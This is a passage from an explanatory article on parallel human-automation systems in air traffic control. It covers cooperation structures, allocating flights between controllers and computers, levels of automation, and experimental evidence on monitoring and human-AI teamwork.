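# Parallel human-automation systems: when people and machines both take the initiative

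## What is a parallel human-automation system, and how does it differ from delegation?

In a parallel human-automation system, a person and a machine work on the same process, and each can decide and act without waiting for the other. Engineers also call this a horizontal system. In a serial system, the output of one has to pass through the other, as when a computer proposes a step and a person approves it. The main case of a parallel system is air traffic control, where French engineers developed the idea from the late 1980s onward. Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre, which handles traffic above 24,500 feet over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and part of Germany, is developing an airspace in which a computer would handle the routine flights and controllers would keep the complex ones.

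An air traffic controller looks after a block of airspace called a sector. The controller watches the flights on a radar screen, looks for conflicts (pairs of aircraft on course to come too close to each other) and prevents them by sending clearances, which are instructions to change altitude or heading, for example. *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control* (de Rooij, 2025) describes the crew of two that handles a sector for cruising traffic. The executive controller talks to the pilots and has the final say over the sector, while the coordinating controller makes arrangements with neighbouring sectors and keeps the executive's workload manageable.

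Suppose such a sector holds twenty flights and the controller works with a computer. In a serial arrangement, the computer examines all twenty. When it finds two on course to come too close, it works out a solution and displays it, but nothing is sent to the aircraft until the controller checks the solution and presses a button. In a parallel arrangement, the computer handles eight of the flights and the controller handles the other twelve. Each sends clearances to its own flights and keeps those flights apart from one another.

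The parallel version was hardly practical when controllers gave every clearance by voice, because a radio frequency carries one speaker at a time. A data link sends clearances as digital messages, so a person and a computer can instruct several aircraft at once without disrupting each other's work. Since 2020, nearly all flights above 28,500 feet in European airspace have had to carry data link equipment.

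### Vertical and horizontal, serial and parallel

Patrick Millot, an engineer at the University of Valenciennes, distinguished vertical from horizontal cooperation in 1988. *Cooperation between Humans and Machines* (Lemoine, Debernard and colleagues, 1996) describes both. In vertical cooperation, the operator is responsible for every variable of the process and asks the computer for advice, but the computer does not act on the process itself. The computer may give hints that lead the operator to the answer, which maintains the operator's knowledge but takes too long in an emergency. Or it may give a finished solution, for use when stress has impaired the operator's judgement. The operator may disagree with that solution, so the designer has to add an interface that shows the computer's reasoning and lets the operator quickly find out which of them is wrong.

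In horizontal cooperation, the computer's output goes directly to the control system of the process, so the computer has to reason in real time. Lemoine and colleagues place the operator and the computer "on the same hierarchical level". The purpose was to relieve an overloaded operator. A task allocator indicates to both which tasks each is responsible for, so that they do not issue contradictory commands.

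A machine can be a horizontal partner even if its abilities are very limited. The first version of the French computer controller, an expert system named SAINTEX, could resolve only conflicts between two aircraft in level flight, and only by turning one of them aside. Once it was responsible for a conflict, it sent the order to turn at the time it had calculated, and after the danger had passed it sent a second order to return the aircraft to its original heading. SAINTEX was a horizontal partner because it sent these orders directly to the aircraft, without a person relaying them.

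Millot kept the two terms in a 1995 chapter with Mandiau. Millot and Lemoine (1998), in *An attempt for generic concepts toward human-machine cooperation*, also called the vertical structure hierarchical and the horizontal one heterarchical, and warned that choosing a structure does not by itself produce cooperation. They took their definition of cooperation from psychologists. Two agents cooperate if each pursues goals and can interfere with the other's goals, resources or procedures, and each also tries to detect and handle that interference to make the other's work easier. If a computer clears its own eight flights without regard to the controller's plans for the other twelve, the structure is horizontal, but the computer does not meet the second half of this definition.

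The terms serial and parallel come from a different line of research, on how people cope with automation. De Rooij takes them from Endsley's review of the lessons of that research, *From Here to Autonomy* (2017). In serial automation, a person has to monitor the machine or accept and reject its proposals, while in parallel automation the machine has enough authority to make decisions without human input. De Rooij treats serial as equivalent to vertical and parallel as equivalent to horizontal.

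In simple cases, Millot's distinction between vertical and horizontal systems matches Endsley's between serial and parallel ones. A computer that only gives advice is vertical and serial, and a computer that handles its own flights is horizontal and parallel. But the two distinctions don't always match, because Millot's concerns which outputs reach the process, while Endsley's concerns who has to attend to whose work. In *Towards a Multi-sector cooperation in Air-Traffic Control*, Guiost, Debernard and colleagues give a strict version of Millot's criterion, in which the support tools in a vertical structure can never act on the system. By that test their own system, AMANDA, is not vertical, since its computer can send instructions to aircraft. But it is still serial, because the controllers define each conflict and choose the strategy for it, the computer calculates a solution that fits,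 and the executive controller evaluates the solution before deciding whether to let the computer send it.

Supervision is harder to classify. The machine selects a solution and carries it out while a person watches and overrides what seems wrong. The system is horizontal by Millot's criterion, because the machine issues a clearance without waiting for a person. But in Endsley's terms, as de Rooij reports them, the duty to monitor is serial. It seems best to keep "serial" for arrangements in which an output has to pass through someone, and to treat supervision as a mixture. The machine is free to act, but the person still has to look at every flight, so the two have divided very little of the work.

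### Heterarchy: order without a fixed top

The term heterarchy began in neurophysiology. McCulloch (1945), in *A Heterarchy of Values Determined by the Topology of Nervous Nets*, asked what a nervous system must be like if its owner prefers A to B, B to C, and yet C to A. McCulloch traced the usual idea of a hierarchy of values to the structure of the church. In such a hierarchy, each goal can inhibit all the goals below it, one goal ranks above the rest, and anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. The circuits for this ranking fit on a flat sheet, one inside another, with no lines crossing. Circular preferences require a crossing, or a doughnut-shaped surface instead of a flat one, and six neurons are enough to produce them. McCulloch denied that such preferences are inconsistent, since they have an order, though no single scale of values can express it.

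Computer scientists later borrowed the word "heterarchy" for programs whose subroutines can call one another, so that none is the highest. The anthropologist Carole Crumley brought it to the study of human societies. She defines elements as heterarchical when they are unranked or can be ranked in more than one way, and she repeats this definition in the Independent Media Institute's *Rethinking Rank and Privilege in Human Societies* (2025).

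The second half of that definition is more useful here. The Independent Media Institute's *How Can the Study of Hierarchy-Heterarchy Influence the Future* (2025) gives the example of a club whose members have equal membership, but where seniority can carry privileges when the club makes a decision. The same people form a heterarchy and a hierarchy at the same time, in different respects.

In work on human-machine systems, "heterarchy" has mostly kept only the first half of its meaning. De Rooij describes it as a "level playing field" on which both sides can take initiative and execute actions, citing Pacaux-Lemoine and Flemisch's 2019 work on layers of shared control and Rieth and Hagemann's *Automation as an equal team player for humans* (2021), an analysis of experts' views on teams of people and machines. De Rooij also assumes throughout that final responsibility for every flight stays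 with the controller. These two positions are consistent if the controller and the machine are equals in some matters but not others.

### Three rights

An agent's initiative, authority to act, and right to reassign tasks are separate. Initiative is the ability to start an action without being asked. Authority to act is permission to carry out a decision without another agent's approval. *Joining the blunt and the pointy end of the spear* (Flemisch, Abbink and colleagues, 2019) treats this kind of authority as a prerequisite for exercising any control. The right to reassign is permission to change which agent holds a task.

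None of these is the same as competence. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, point out that "autonomy" covers both self-sufficiency (how far a machine can manage without help) and self-directedness (how free it is from outside control). A machine may be able to do every part of a job but not be allowed to start it.

The table sorts six common arrangements by who holds each right over the process. Making a suggestion does not count as starting an action.

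| Arrangement | Who may start an action? | Who may carry it out without approval? | Who may reassign tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Person | Person | Person, who holds all the tasks |
| Approval | Either, but the machine's action waits for consent | Person | Person |
| Supervision | Either | Either, though the person can override the machine | Person |
| Delegation | Person opens the task; the machine may start steps within it | Machine, within the limits the person has set | Person |
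| Divided cases | Each, for its own cases | Each, for its own cases | Depends on the design: the person, a computer or a fixed rule |
| Shared control | Both, on the same control at the same time | Both | Depends on the design |

The middle column groups together several levels of authority. *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005) ranks the authority that a supervisor can give a subordinate. With full authority, the subordinate doesn't have to report back. At successively lower levels, it must report what it did, can be overridden by the supervisor, needs approval before it acts, may only recommend actions, or may only monitor and criticize the supervisor's own work. One job can combine several levels. In Miller's example of an uncrewed aircraft sent to photograph a target, the automation could have full authority over the flight there but only recommend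 how to take the picture.

Miller defines delegation as giving a subordinate responsibility for a task, along with some authority to decide how to do it and access to some resources. That authority can be small but not zero, because a supervisor who keeps every decision saves no work. Supervisory control is closely related to delegation but also includes monitoring. Johnson and colleagues describe it as a person allocating tasks to one or more machines and then watching them, ideally without having to step in.

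In a parallel system, the person and the machine decide and act at the same time, and neither waits for the other. Delegation concerns how the machine came by its task and who can take the task back. A system can be both. If a person hands over a job and then just watches the machine do it, the work is delegated but not parallel. Work can also be parallel without anyone delegating case by case, as when a standing rule assigns every overflight to the computer as soon as the aircraft enters the sector.

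The French experiments included both kinds. In what Lemoine and colleagues call the explicit mode, every conflict began with the controller, who could pass a suitable one to SAINTEX and later take it back. After the handover, SAINTEX worked on its own alongside the controller, but it never took up a conflict the controller had not given it. In the implicit mode, a computer made the transfer whenever its running estimate of the demands on the controller exceeded a maximum. SAINTEX had the same direct link to the aircraft in both modes, but the modes differed in who had the right to reassign conflicts.

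Many systems that their designers call horizontal resemble the explicit mode in this respect. In AMANDA, controllers decide which instructions the computer may send. Guiost and colleagues call this delegation because the controller hands over one small, precise task and keeps the management of the conflict as a whole. Controllers in de Rooij's first experiment also had full control over which flights they gave to the computer. In such systems, the partners' actions are organized heterarchically, but the allocation of work is hierarchical. The partners are at best partly equal, because one can take away all of the other's work and the other cannot do the same.

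In the implicit mode, a single party still controls the allocation, but that party is now a computer. The controller's power in the explicit mode was also limited, because SAINTEX classified the conflicts and so determined which ones the controller could pass on. A system that was heterarchical in allocation too would let either side propose or make a transfer. The closest research tradition is mixed-initiative interaction, in which either the person or the machine can start an exchange about what to perceive, how to solve the problem or who should act, and the designer does not fix these roles beforehand. Johnson and colleagues credit this tradition with the insight that people can work in parallel alongside autonomous systems, but they complain that in practice its researchers have concentrated on passing tasks and authority back and forth, and have neglected how the partners depend on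 each other while they work.

### Why one scale of automation is not enough

Engineers usually describe the division of work between people and machines by a level of automation. The best-known list, which has ten levels, comes from Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank's 1978 study of remotely operated underwater robots. In the usual condensed version, the person does everything at level 1. At level 4 the computer suggests one course of action, at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto, and at level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the person. In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens refined the scheme by letting a system have a different level at each of four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and implementing it. SESAR, the European programme for modernising air traffic management,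 has its own scale. The 2025 edition of its plan dropped level 5, full automation, so the scale now runs from 0 to 4.

Such lists are useful for describing a single decision, which is what Sheridan and Verplank made theirs for. Johnson and colleagues recall that the table's title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step". Later authors applied it to whole systems and teams, and Sheridan remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than anyone expected. These authors also carried over two assumptions from the list. The first is that only the person can request options and only the computer reports back, so the person always starts. The second is that request, proposal, approval and execution happen in sequence, although in most teamwork the members are busy at the same time.

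A parallel system violates both assumptions. In the earlier example of a sector with twenty flights, the computer's eight flights are at level 10 and the controller's twelve are at level 1. The average level is 4.6, which falls between "the computer suggests" and "the computer acts if the person approves", though no flight in the sector is handled in either of these ways.

De Rooij addresses this by adding a second axis, the share of flights that operate at each level. In what de Rooij calls function-based automation, all flights move up the scale together as the computer takes over one step of the work after another. In constraint-based automation, a few flights go directly to a high level while the others stay where they are, and the number at the high level gradually grows. SESAR has moved partly towards the same idea. Its 2025 plan renamed level 4 from "high automation" to "confined automation",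 in which the machine makes all decisions, but only within a predefined scope.

Two axes describe a shared sector much better than one does, but they leave out how much the two sets of flights interfere with each other. Two sectors can have identical levels and shares and still differ in this respect. If the computer's eight aircraft all cruise well above the controller's twelve, the two agents can nearly ignore each other. If the eight have to climb and descend through the twelve, a clearance from either agent may spoil the other's plan, and the controller has to keep track of aircraft that the computer is steering. De Rooij concludes from such interactions that real traffic can only approximate a truly parallel system, even when the computer and the controller each have their own adjacent sector, because aircraft cross the boundary.

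## Why let the machine act on its own instead of having a person check it?

The usual way to bring a computer into dangerous work is to have it propose actions for a person to approve. Nobody has to trust the machine much, because the person can reject a bad proposal. The argument for letting the machine act on its own is that this safeguard has more drawbacks than it appears to. *Flight-Based Control Allocation* (De Rooij, Tisza and Borst, 2024) makes this argument for air traffic control. A controller may need as long to check a solution as to find one. As the computer takes over more steps of the work, the controller also spends more time watching, and people who mostly watch lose track of the traffic and eventually lose the skill to handle it. If the computer instead handles some flights completely, the controller still does the whole job for the others.

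Experiments give fairly good support to the claim about losing track of the traffic, but the claims about checking time and skill rest mostly on inference. Nearly all of the evidence concerns problems with checking and monitoring, which does not show that dividing the flights works better.

### Automating a step or a whole flight

Function-based automation, the traditional approach, takes over one step at a time for every flight. This lets controllers get used to one new function at a time, and engineers can begin with easy ones, such as transferring a flight to the next sector.

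Partial automation causes trouble when a person and a machine each do part of the same task. De Rooij's example is adaptive cruise control, which slows a car when it comes up behind another. The system cannot reliably predict when the driver will pull out to overtake, so it may brake just as the driver wants to speed up. Engineers have to deal with that problem, but the solution does little for a fully automated car, which has no driver.

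Young and Stanton (2023) advise designers to leave a function with the person until a machine can perform it without human involvement. De Rooij draws on their work. They call this the cliff-edge principle, after the sudden drop in human involvement when the machine takes over. In air traffic control, following it strictly would rule out higher automation for decades. Constraint-based automation shortens the wait by narrowing the range of cases the machine must handle. A machine that can't yet handle every flight may be able to handle simple overflights, much as driverless taxis operate only in some city districts.

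The drawback of letting the machine act on its own is that someone has to know beforehand which flights it can handle. A person who checks every proposal has a chance to notice a flight that is beyond the machine's abilities, but without that check, perhaps nobody looks until something has gone wrong.

In its automation project, ARGOS, Maastricht plans to have the computer first suggest a plan for every flight and wait for a controller's approval, so that controllers can learn to trust it. Later, the computer will carry out its own plans for flights that an algorithm assigns to it. De Rooij, Tisza and Borst think function-based automation may suit autopilots and warning systems, but they criticize its use for work that takes more thought.

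### How long does a check take?

To judge a computer's proposal that an aircraft turn left, the controller has to know which other aircraft the turn avoids, whether it will bring the flight close to a third one, and whether it fits the controller's plans for the rest of the sector. That means reading the traffic again, which is a large part of solving the problem. De Rooij compares the computer to a trainee whose every action an experienced controller has to watch. Controllers also have individual styles and more readily accept proposals that resemble what they would have done themselves, so a sound but unfamiliar solution may take the longest to check.

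De Rooij, relying on Endsley's 2017 review of automation research, says only that checking a solution may take as much analysis time as finding one, or more. That claim is based on reasoning rather than measurement, and better displays could also make checks much quicker. In 2020, Maastricht began to mark occupied flight levels in colour in the menus that controllers use to enter clearances. In 2024 it added a display of the combinations of altitude and heading that are free of conflicts for the next eight minutes. With tools like these, a controller might be able to check some proposals almost at a glance.

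A small calculation shows how much depends on the length of a check. Suppose there are *n* flights and the controller needs *c* seconds to check the computer's proposal for each. Checking them all costs *n·c*. If the computer instead takes a share *a* of the flights, the controller decides the rest, at *d* seconds each. The controller also has to sort out *m* cases in which the computer's flights interfere with the controller's, at *r* seconds each. Dividing the flights then costs the controller

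*n*(1 − *a*)·*d* + *m·r*.

In an invented example with 20 flights, a person takes 45 seconds to check a decision, 60 seconds to make one, and 90 seconds to deal with each case of interference. Checking all 20 flights takes 20 × 45 = 900 seconds. If the computer handles half the flights on its own, the person spends 10 × 60 = 600 seconds on the rest, plus 90 seconds for each case of interference. The total is 870 seconds with three cases and 960 with four, so dividing the flights takes less time only if *m*, the number of cases, is 3 or fewer.

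In general, dividing the flights saves the controller time if *m* is smaller than *n*[*c* − (1 − *a*)*d*]/*r*. If the expression in square brackets is zero or negative, dividing them saves no time even when no flights interfere. With the times above, the computer has to take more than a quarter of the flights before the controller can save any time. This is awkward for a cautious introduction, which would naturally begin by giving the computer only a few flights.

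The table varies one assumption at a time. All the figures are invented.

| Change to the example | Checking all 20 flights | Dividing, before any interference | Most cases of interference at which dividing still wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 900 s | 600 s | 3 |
| A check takes as long as a decision (60 s) | 1,200 s | 600 s | 6 |
| The computer takes only four flights | 900 s | 960 s | Dividing always loses |
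| The computer takes the ten easiest flights, and the others need 80 s each | 900 s | 800 s | 1 |
| The controller still looks at each of the computer's flights for 15 s | 900 s | 750 s | 1 |

The bottom two rows seem closest to real plans. Maastricht intends to give the computer the routine flights, so the flights left for the controller will take longer than average. A controller who remains responsible for every flight may well want to monitor the computer's flights too. If that takes 30 seconds per flight, it cancels all the time saved. A parallel system saves time only to the extent that the person leaves the machine's cases alone.

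Interference also depends on how the flights are split between the person and the computer. Twenty flights make 190 pairs. If each side holds ten flights, 100 of those pairs have one flight on each side, but if the computer holds only four, 64 do. A random, even split therefore gives the most opportunities for interference, and the designer has to choose the flights with some care to stay under a limit as low as three.

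### What happens to people who only watch

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation" in 1983. Designers automate what they can and leave a person to step in when the machine fails. But the machine tends to fail in difficult situations, and the person then has to take over a task they weren't involved in and have practiced less than before. Dekker and Woods call this kind of work management by exception and describe its dilemma in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*. A controller who steps in early may spoil a plan that would have worked, while one who waits may have too little time to act.

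Engineers call the resulting loss of awareness the out-of-the-loop problem. Willems and Truitt (1999), in *Implications of Reduced Involvement in En Route Air Traffic Control*, tested for it with sixteen controllers from twelve American centres. Each controller worked four half-hour simulations, two with lighter traffic and two with heavy traffic. At each traffic level, the controller ran the sector as usual in one simulation and only monitored it in the other, where the aircraft followed flight plans that already kept them apart. About every five minutes, an experimenter rang the controller's landline and asked a question, such as which of two aircraft was higher. The controllers could look at the screen while they answered, so their response times measured how quickly they could find information about the traffic rather than how much they remembered.

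Controllers took about twice as long to answer questions about the present situation when monitoring heavy traffic as in any of the other three conditions. Monitoring made no difference in lighter traffic, and it had no effect on answers about where aircraft would be later. After each simulation, the controllers matched labels to aircraft from memory, and they got fewer right if they had only monitored. Yet they rated their own awareness about equally in both roles. This is perhaps the most worrying result, because a supervisor who doesn't notice the loss of awareness has no reason to ask for help.

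Metzger and Parasuraman (2001) made a similar comparison and measured how early controllers noticed potential conflicts. According to *Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control*, a set of notes on their paper, controllers flagged a conflict 251 seconds ahead on average when they were in control and 197 seconds ahead when they were monitoring. Monitoring delayed detection by nearly two minutes in heavy traffic, with about 17 aircraft on the screen, but caused no delay in moderate traffic, with about 11. Controllers did not miss significantly more conflicts when monitoring, though they missed far more in heavy traffic (65%) than in moderate traffic (15%). Monitoring felt easier to the controllers in Willems and Truitt's simulations, but it had no significant effect on workload in Metzger and Parasuraman's.

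These results show that passive monitoring is harmful in heavy traffic, but they don't carry over directly to computers, because both experiments imitated a 1990s plan called Free Flight, in which pilots would keep their own aircraft apart. Applying the results to automation requires assuming that the harm comes from the controller's loss of authority, whether pilots or a computer receive it.

Not all the research agrees. Willems and Truitt cite a series of studies from 1993 and 1994 on removing the paper strips on which controllers noted each flight's progress. Losing that manual work did not harm the controllers' thinking, and the time it freed may have helped. Only some kinds of activity seem to keep people aware.

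Neither experiment tested a controller who handles twelve flights and leaves eight to a computer. Such a controller would probably have good awareness of the twelve. Awareness of the other eight could be as poor as a monitor's or poorer, since a monitor is at least supposed to look at them. This matters mainly when one of the eight interferes with the controller's traffic or the computer hands a flight back. Dividing the flights therefore confines the out-of-the-loop problem to part of the traffic but doesn't remove it. De Rooij's simulator trials, in which Maastricht controllers worked alongside an automated system, provide more direct evidence on attention and workload.

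### Does the controller keep the skill?

De Rooij cites controllers' reports from the COVID-19 pandemic as evidence of skill loss. Traffic fell to historic lows, and controllers said their skills had eroded. They had to spend more time in simulators to stay proficient under heavy traffic. The evidence is self-reported, and no computer had taken over any part of the work.

The pandemic is also an odd example to use in favour of dividing flights between controllers and computers. Controllers still did the whole job for each aircraft they handled, as they would in a parallel system, but they had fewer aircraft and so lost practice at handling many at once. A controller who gives eight of twenty flights to a computer might lose the same practice.

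The planners would presumably answer that controllers won't have fewer flights. Maastricht hopes that the same staff can handle larger or busier sectors once the computer handles the routine traffic. A controller could then have twenty complex flights while the computer had another twenty simple ones. This would preserve skill at the complex work, but if the computer failed, one person would have forty flights, more than that person had ever handled. Practice on whole cases maintains the ability to solve them, probably better than watching does, but there is little reason to think it also prepares someone to take over everything at once.

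### Does a person's check make the decision better?

If a person's check made decisions much better, saving time would be a poor reason to drop it. One of the first relevant experiments is Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). They split a control task into four roles: monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. Thirty people did the task at various levels of automation, with the person, the computer or both in each role. The automation occasionally failed.

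Performance was significantly worse when the person and the computer generated options jointly than when either did so alone. This finding is about generating options, so it doesn't cover a controller who only accepts or rejects one finished proposal. Guiost and colleagues, who used the experiment in designing their own system for controllers, nevertheless described the result as a drawback of shared decision-making in general.

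In the same experiment, people performed best when the computer carried out the actions, but only as long as everything worked. After a failure, those who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well, much as Bainbridge's argument would predict. When the computer selected the option, people had a lower workload and better awareness, though performance improved only slightly. The better awareness fits badly with the idea that people have to make the decisions to keep track of the situation.

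There is far more evidence on people who receive advice from AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. People with AI did considerably better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

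The average hides a large difference between cases. When the person was better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding the person lowered performance (*g* = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the most likely explanation is that people who are worse at a task are also worse at telling when the AI is wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one study that used the same design for several tasks:

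| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% correct | 69% correct |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% correct | 73% correct | 90% correct |

The reviewers would have done better to let the AI decide alone, but the bird watchers were right to make the final choice themselves. On average across the 106 experiments, the AI's explanations and stated confidence made no significant difference.

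The pattern has continued with newer AI systems. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a self-updating successor to the same meta-analysis, estimates the benefit of adding AI at *g* = 0.53, based on 1,955 comparisons with people alone. In the 171 comparisons that also included the AI alone, the combination again did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35). The confidence intervals of the old and new estimates overlap, so we can't conclude that checking has become less useful, only that the loss remains.

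This is good evidence against having people approve the decisions of a machine that is better than they are, but it doesn't yet support dividing whole cases between them. Only three of the 106 experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the work in advance. Their combined result was positive (*g* = 0.22), but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could easily be zero or negative. Those experiments also divided tasks into parts, which is closer to function-based automation than to giving each side its own flights.

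The experiments may also underestimate how well a person can check a machine. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that most of the studies didn't tell participants how their decisions had turned out. Joint results were somewhat better in the studies that did, though the difference was tentative. Explanations were associated with a gain when people also received this feedback and with a loss when they didn't. Controllers see within minutes whether two aircraft pass safely, so they could learn a computer's weaknesses in a way that most participants in these experiments could not.

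People can improve on a fairly strong machine, too. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), 667 people answered questions with help from one of two language models, GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4o raised their performance by an average of 24 percentage points, and Llama by 16. People using GPT-4o also did better than GPT-4o alone. Both models date from 2024 and are now far behind the best. If the pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found holds, people will find it harder to improve on stronger models.

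The most favourable evidence for using people and machines on the same case comes from medicine. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined doctors and AI models were more accurate than doctors or models alone, because people and machines made different mistakes that partly cancelled out. But these groups pooled separate diagnoses, whereas a doctor asked to approve the machine's diagnosis has already seen its answer and may repeat its mistake. Pooling also can't relieve an overloaded controller, because the person and the machine each do all the work.

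The meta-analyses compare average performance, but in air traffic control the rare error that brings two aircraft together matters most. A checker who slightly lowers the average but catches most of the worst errors could be well worth having. However, a checker may not catch those errors, because the monitors in heavy traffic were slower to notice conflicts, and that is where a late warning is most dangerous.

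### Effort, and the case for stopping halfway

People may also take less care when they believe somebody else is doing the same work, which psychologists call social loafing. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) tested for this with 42 people who searched pictures of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone, and the other half received boards that a robot had already inspected and marked. Those who followed the robot searched for about as long as those who worked alone and covered about as much of each board. But towards the end, after they had seen how well the robot did, they found fewer of the defects it had missed. In an earlier experiment by Cymek, people who monitored an automated process with a partner checked it less often than people who monitored it alone.

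In both experiments, two agents were covering the same work, so the results are stronger evidence against having a person check the machine than against other ways of putting people next to capable machines. If each flight has one handler, the controller can't assume that the computer will catch a mistake with the controller's own flights. The results apply to a parallel system mainly when the controller is supposed to back up the computer on its flights, or comes to believe that the computer is backing up the controller. No one has shown that dividing the cases prevents loafing, but it does remove the overlap that seems to cause it.

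Other researchers would keep the person and the machine on the same cases but divide the steps more carefully. Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, study intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep operators involved and aware. They combine these with adaptive automation, which shifts control between the person and the machine to manage the person's workload. The 1999 experiment gives this approach some support, since awareness rose when the computer took over selecting the options. De Rooij also reports an air traffic control study by Martin and colleagues (2016) in which full automation led to worse overall performance than an intermediate level that involved both the person and the computer. But partial automation can also add to the person's work, as McDonnell and colleagues (2023) found with drivers.

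Intermediate and constraint-based automation can be combined. A computer could handle eight flights by itself and also warn the controller about conflicts among the other twelve, and de Rooij concludes that such a combination may give the best teamwork. De Rooij's trials of shared airspace compared different ways of allocating flights, but never had controllers handle the same traffic by approving a computer's proposals for every flight, so how the combination compares with ordinary checking still has to be inferred.

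## How is the work divided between person and machine?

The French engineers of the 1990s mainly studied whether the controller, a computer, or the two together should decide which flights go to the controller and which to the machine. More recently, researchers at Delft University of Technology have looked for a rule that gives the machine the simple flights without leaving too many of them in the way of the controller's flights.

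### Who assigns the work?

In explicit allocation, the person assigns the work. SPECTRA, the simulator in which Lemoine and colleagues tested SAINTEX, used a special colour to mark the conflicts that SAINTEX could solve. The electronic strip for each flight showed the turn that SAINTEX proposed and its deadline for sending the order.

In this mode, the controller decides which conflicts to give to the machine. It is fairly easy to build, but deciding takes effort when the controller is already overloaded. The mode also gave the executive controller part of the coordinating controller's job, because allocating conflicts requires predicting them and judging the workload.

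In implicit allocation, a computer assigns the work, so the controller spends no effort on assigning it. Finding a criterion is difficult. In 1986 Greenstein and Revesman proposed predicting what the operator would do next and giving the machine the rest. Lemoine and colleagues considered this hardly feasible because human decisions are hard to model, and used an estimate of workload instead. Their results seemed to favour the implicit mode, but controllers disliked it because they couldn't change an allocation when SAINTEX's solution wasn't the best.

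Assisted explicit allocation is a compromise in which a planning program named PLAF allocates each conflict and the coordinating controller can change the allocation. This moves the job from the executive controller to the coordinating controller, who learns of conflicts earlier and may have more time. PLAF's screen shows about thirty minutes of predicted traffic, including the conflicts and the periods when the executive controller is likely to be overloaded, so both controllers can see the reason for an allocation.

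The drawbacks are a third, rather crowded screen and the need for a second person with time to look at it. The coordinating controller must also avoid reassigning a conflict that the executive controller is already working on. If the coordinating controller is too busy to review PLAF's choices, the mode is implicit in practice.

### How SPECTRA chose a conflict to transfer

In the implicit mode, the first version of SPECTRA worked as follows:

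1. SAINTEX projected the paths of the aircraft in or near the sector and listed the conflicts.
2. It classified each conflict by its geometry, such as head-on or crossing, and marked the ones it could solve. For each of these, it calculated a turn and the latest time for sending the order.
3. The allocator estimated the demands that the current tasks placed on the controller.
4. If the estimate exceeded a set maximum, the allocator gave SAINTEX the solvable conflict with the nearest deadline. Otherwise, the conflict stayed with the controller.

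Suppose the controller is over the limit and SAINTEX could solve three of the conflicts, with deadlines in two, five and nine minutes. The allocator transfers the one due in two minutes, probably because SAINTEX will soon be unable to solve it. But one of the others might take the controller more effort, and the controller is most likely to be thinking already about the one that was transferred.

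A more serious flaw is that the allocator reacted only to the present load. Suppose a conflict that SAINTEX can solve appears when the controller has little to do. The load is below the limit, so the allocator gives it to the controller. Then a second conflict appears that SAINTEX can't solve. The controller is now overloaded, but it is too late to give the first conflict to SAINTEX.

PLAF addresses this by treating the coming traffic as a scheduling problem. Each task has a start time, a due time, a duration and a mark showing whether SAINTEX could do it. PLAF looks for groups of tasks that one person can't complete without doing two at once. It then tries to split each group so that the controller's tasks don't overlap and SAINTEX can do each of the others.

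In an invented example, three conflicts appear at 10:00, each needs three minutes of attention, and all must be solved by 10:06. That is nine minutes of work in six minutes. If SAINTEX can solve one of the conflicts, PLAF assigns that one to it, and the controller has just enough time for the other two. If SAINTEX can't solve any of them, no allocation helps, and the coordinating controller has to change the traffic itself, for example by delaying an aircraft.

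### A lower limit on workload

SPECTRA's allocator had an upper limit on workload but no lower one. An earlier method by Millot and Kamoun (1988), which Lemoine and colleagues describe, had both. It was for a continuous industrial process, in which an operator and a computer each control some of the variables. The method changes the number of variables each of them has, step by step, in search of the best performance of the whole process. If the operator has *x* variables, performance is *J*(*x*) and workload is *W*(*x*), the problem is to

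maximise *J*(*x*) subject to *W*min ≤ *W*(*x*) ≤ *W*max.

For example, the process might run best with the operator handling three variables, but that would leave the operator with too little to do. The method would then give the operator a fourth and accept slightly worse performance. In a laboratory simulation with added disturbances, the method kept performance near the optimum and the operator's workload well regulated.

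This method is harder to apply to air traffic. An allocator can't adjust the controller's load freely if SAINTEX can solve only some of the conflicts. It also can't keep moving a conflict between the controller and SAINTEX to find the best division when one of them has to solve it by a deadline.

### Handing over a task or a function

SPECTRA handed over whole tasks. Once SAINTEX had a conflict, it did all the remaining work on it. This works well only if the person and the machine divide the traffic into the same tasks. A controller may see three converging aircraft as a single problem, because turning one of them would keep all three apart. SAINTEX, which dealt with aircraft in pairs, could treat them as three separate conflicts, and its solution to one might spoil the controller's plan for the others.

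Handing over just one function within a task is less demanding. In AMANDA, the later French system, controllers hand over the calculation of a solution to a conflict. They do this for one conflict at a time, unlike in function-based automation. The machine works from the controller's description of the problem, so the two don't have to arrive at the same description separately, but the controller has to enter one each time.

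### What makes a flight complex?

SPECTRA allocated conflicts, but Maastricht plans to allocate whole flights, so its computer needs an estimate of how difficult each flight will be before the flight arrives. Most existing measures describe the complexity of an entire sector, because planners use them to predict how much traffic it can take. They are a poor guide to the difficulty of a single flight, since an aircraft can cross the busiest part of a sector at an altitude no other aircraft is using and need no attention.

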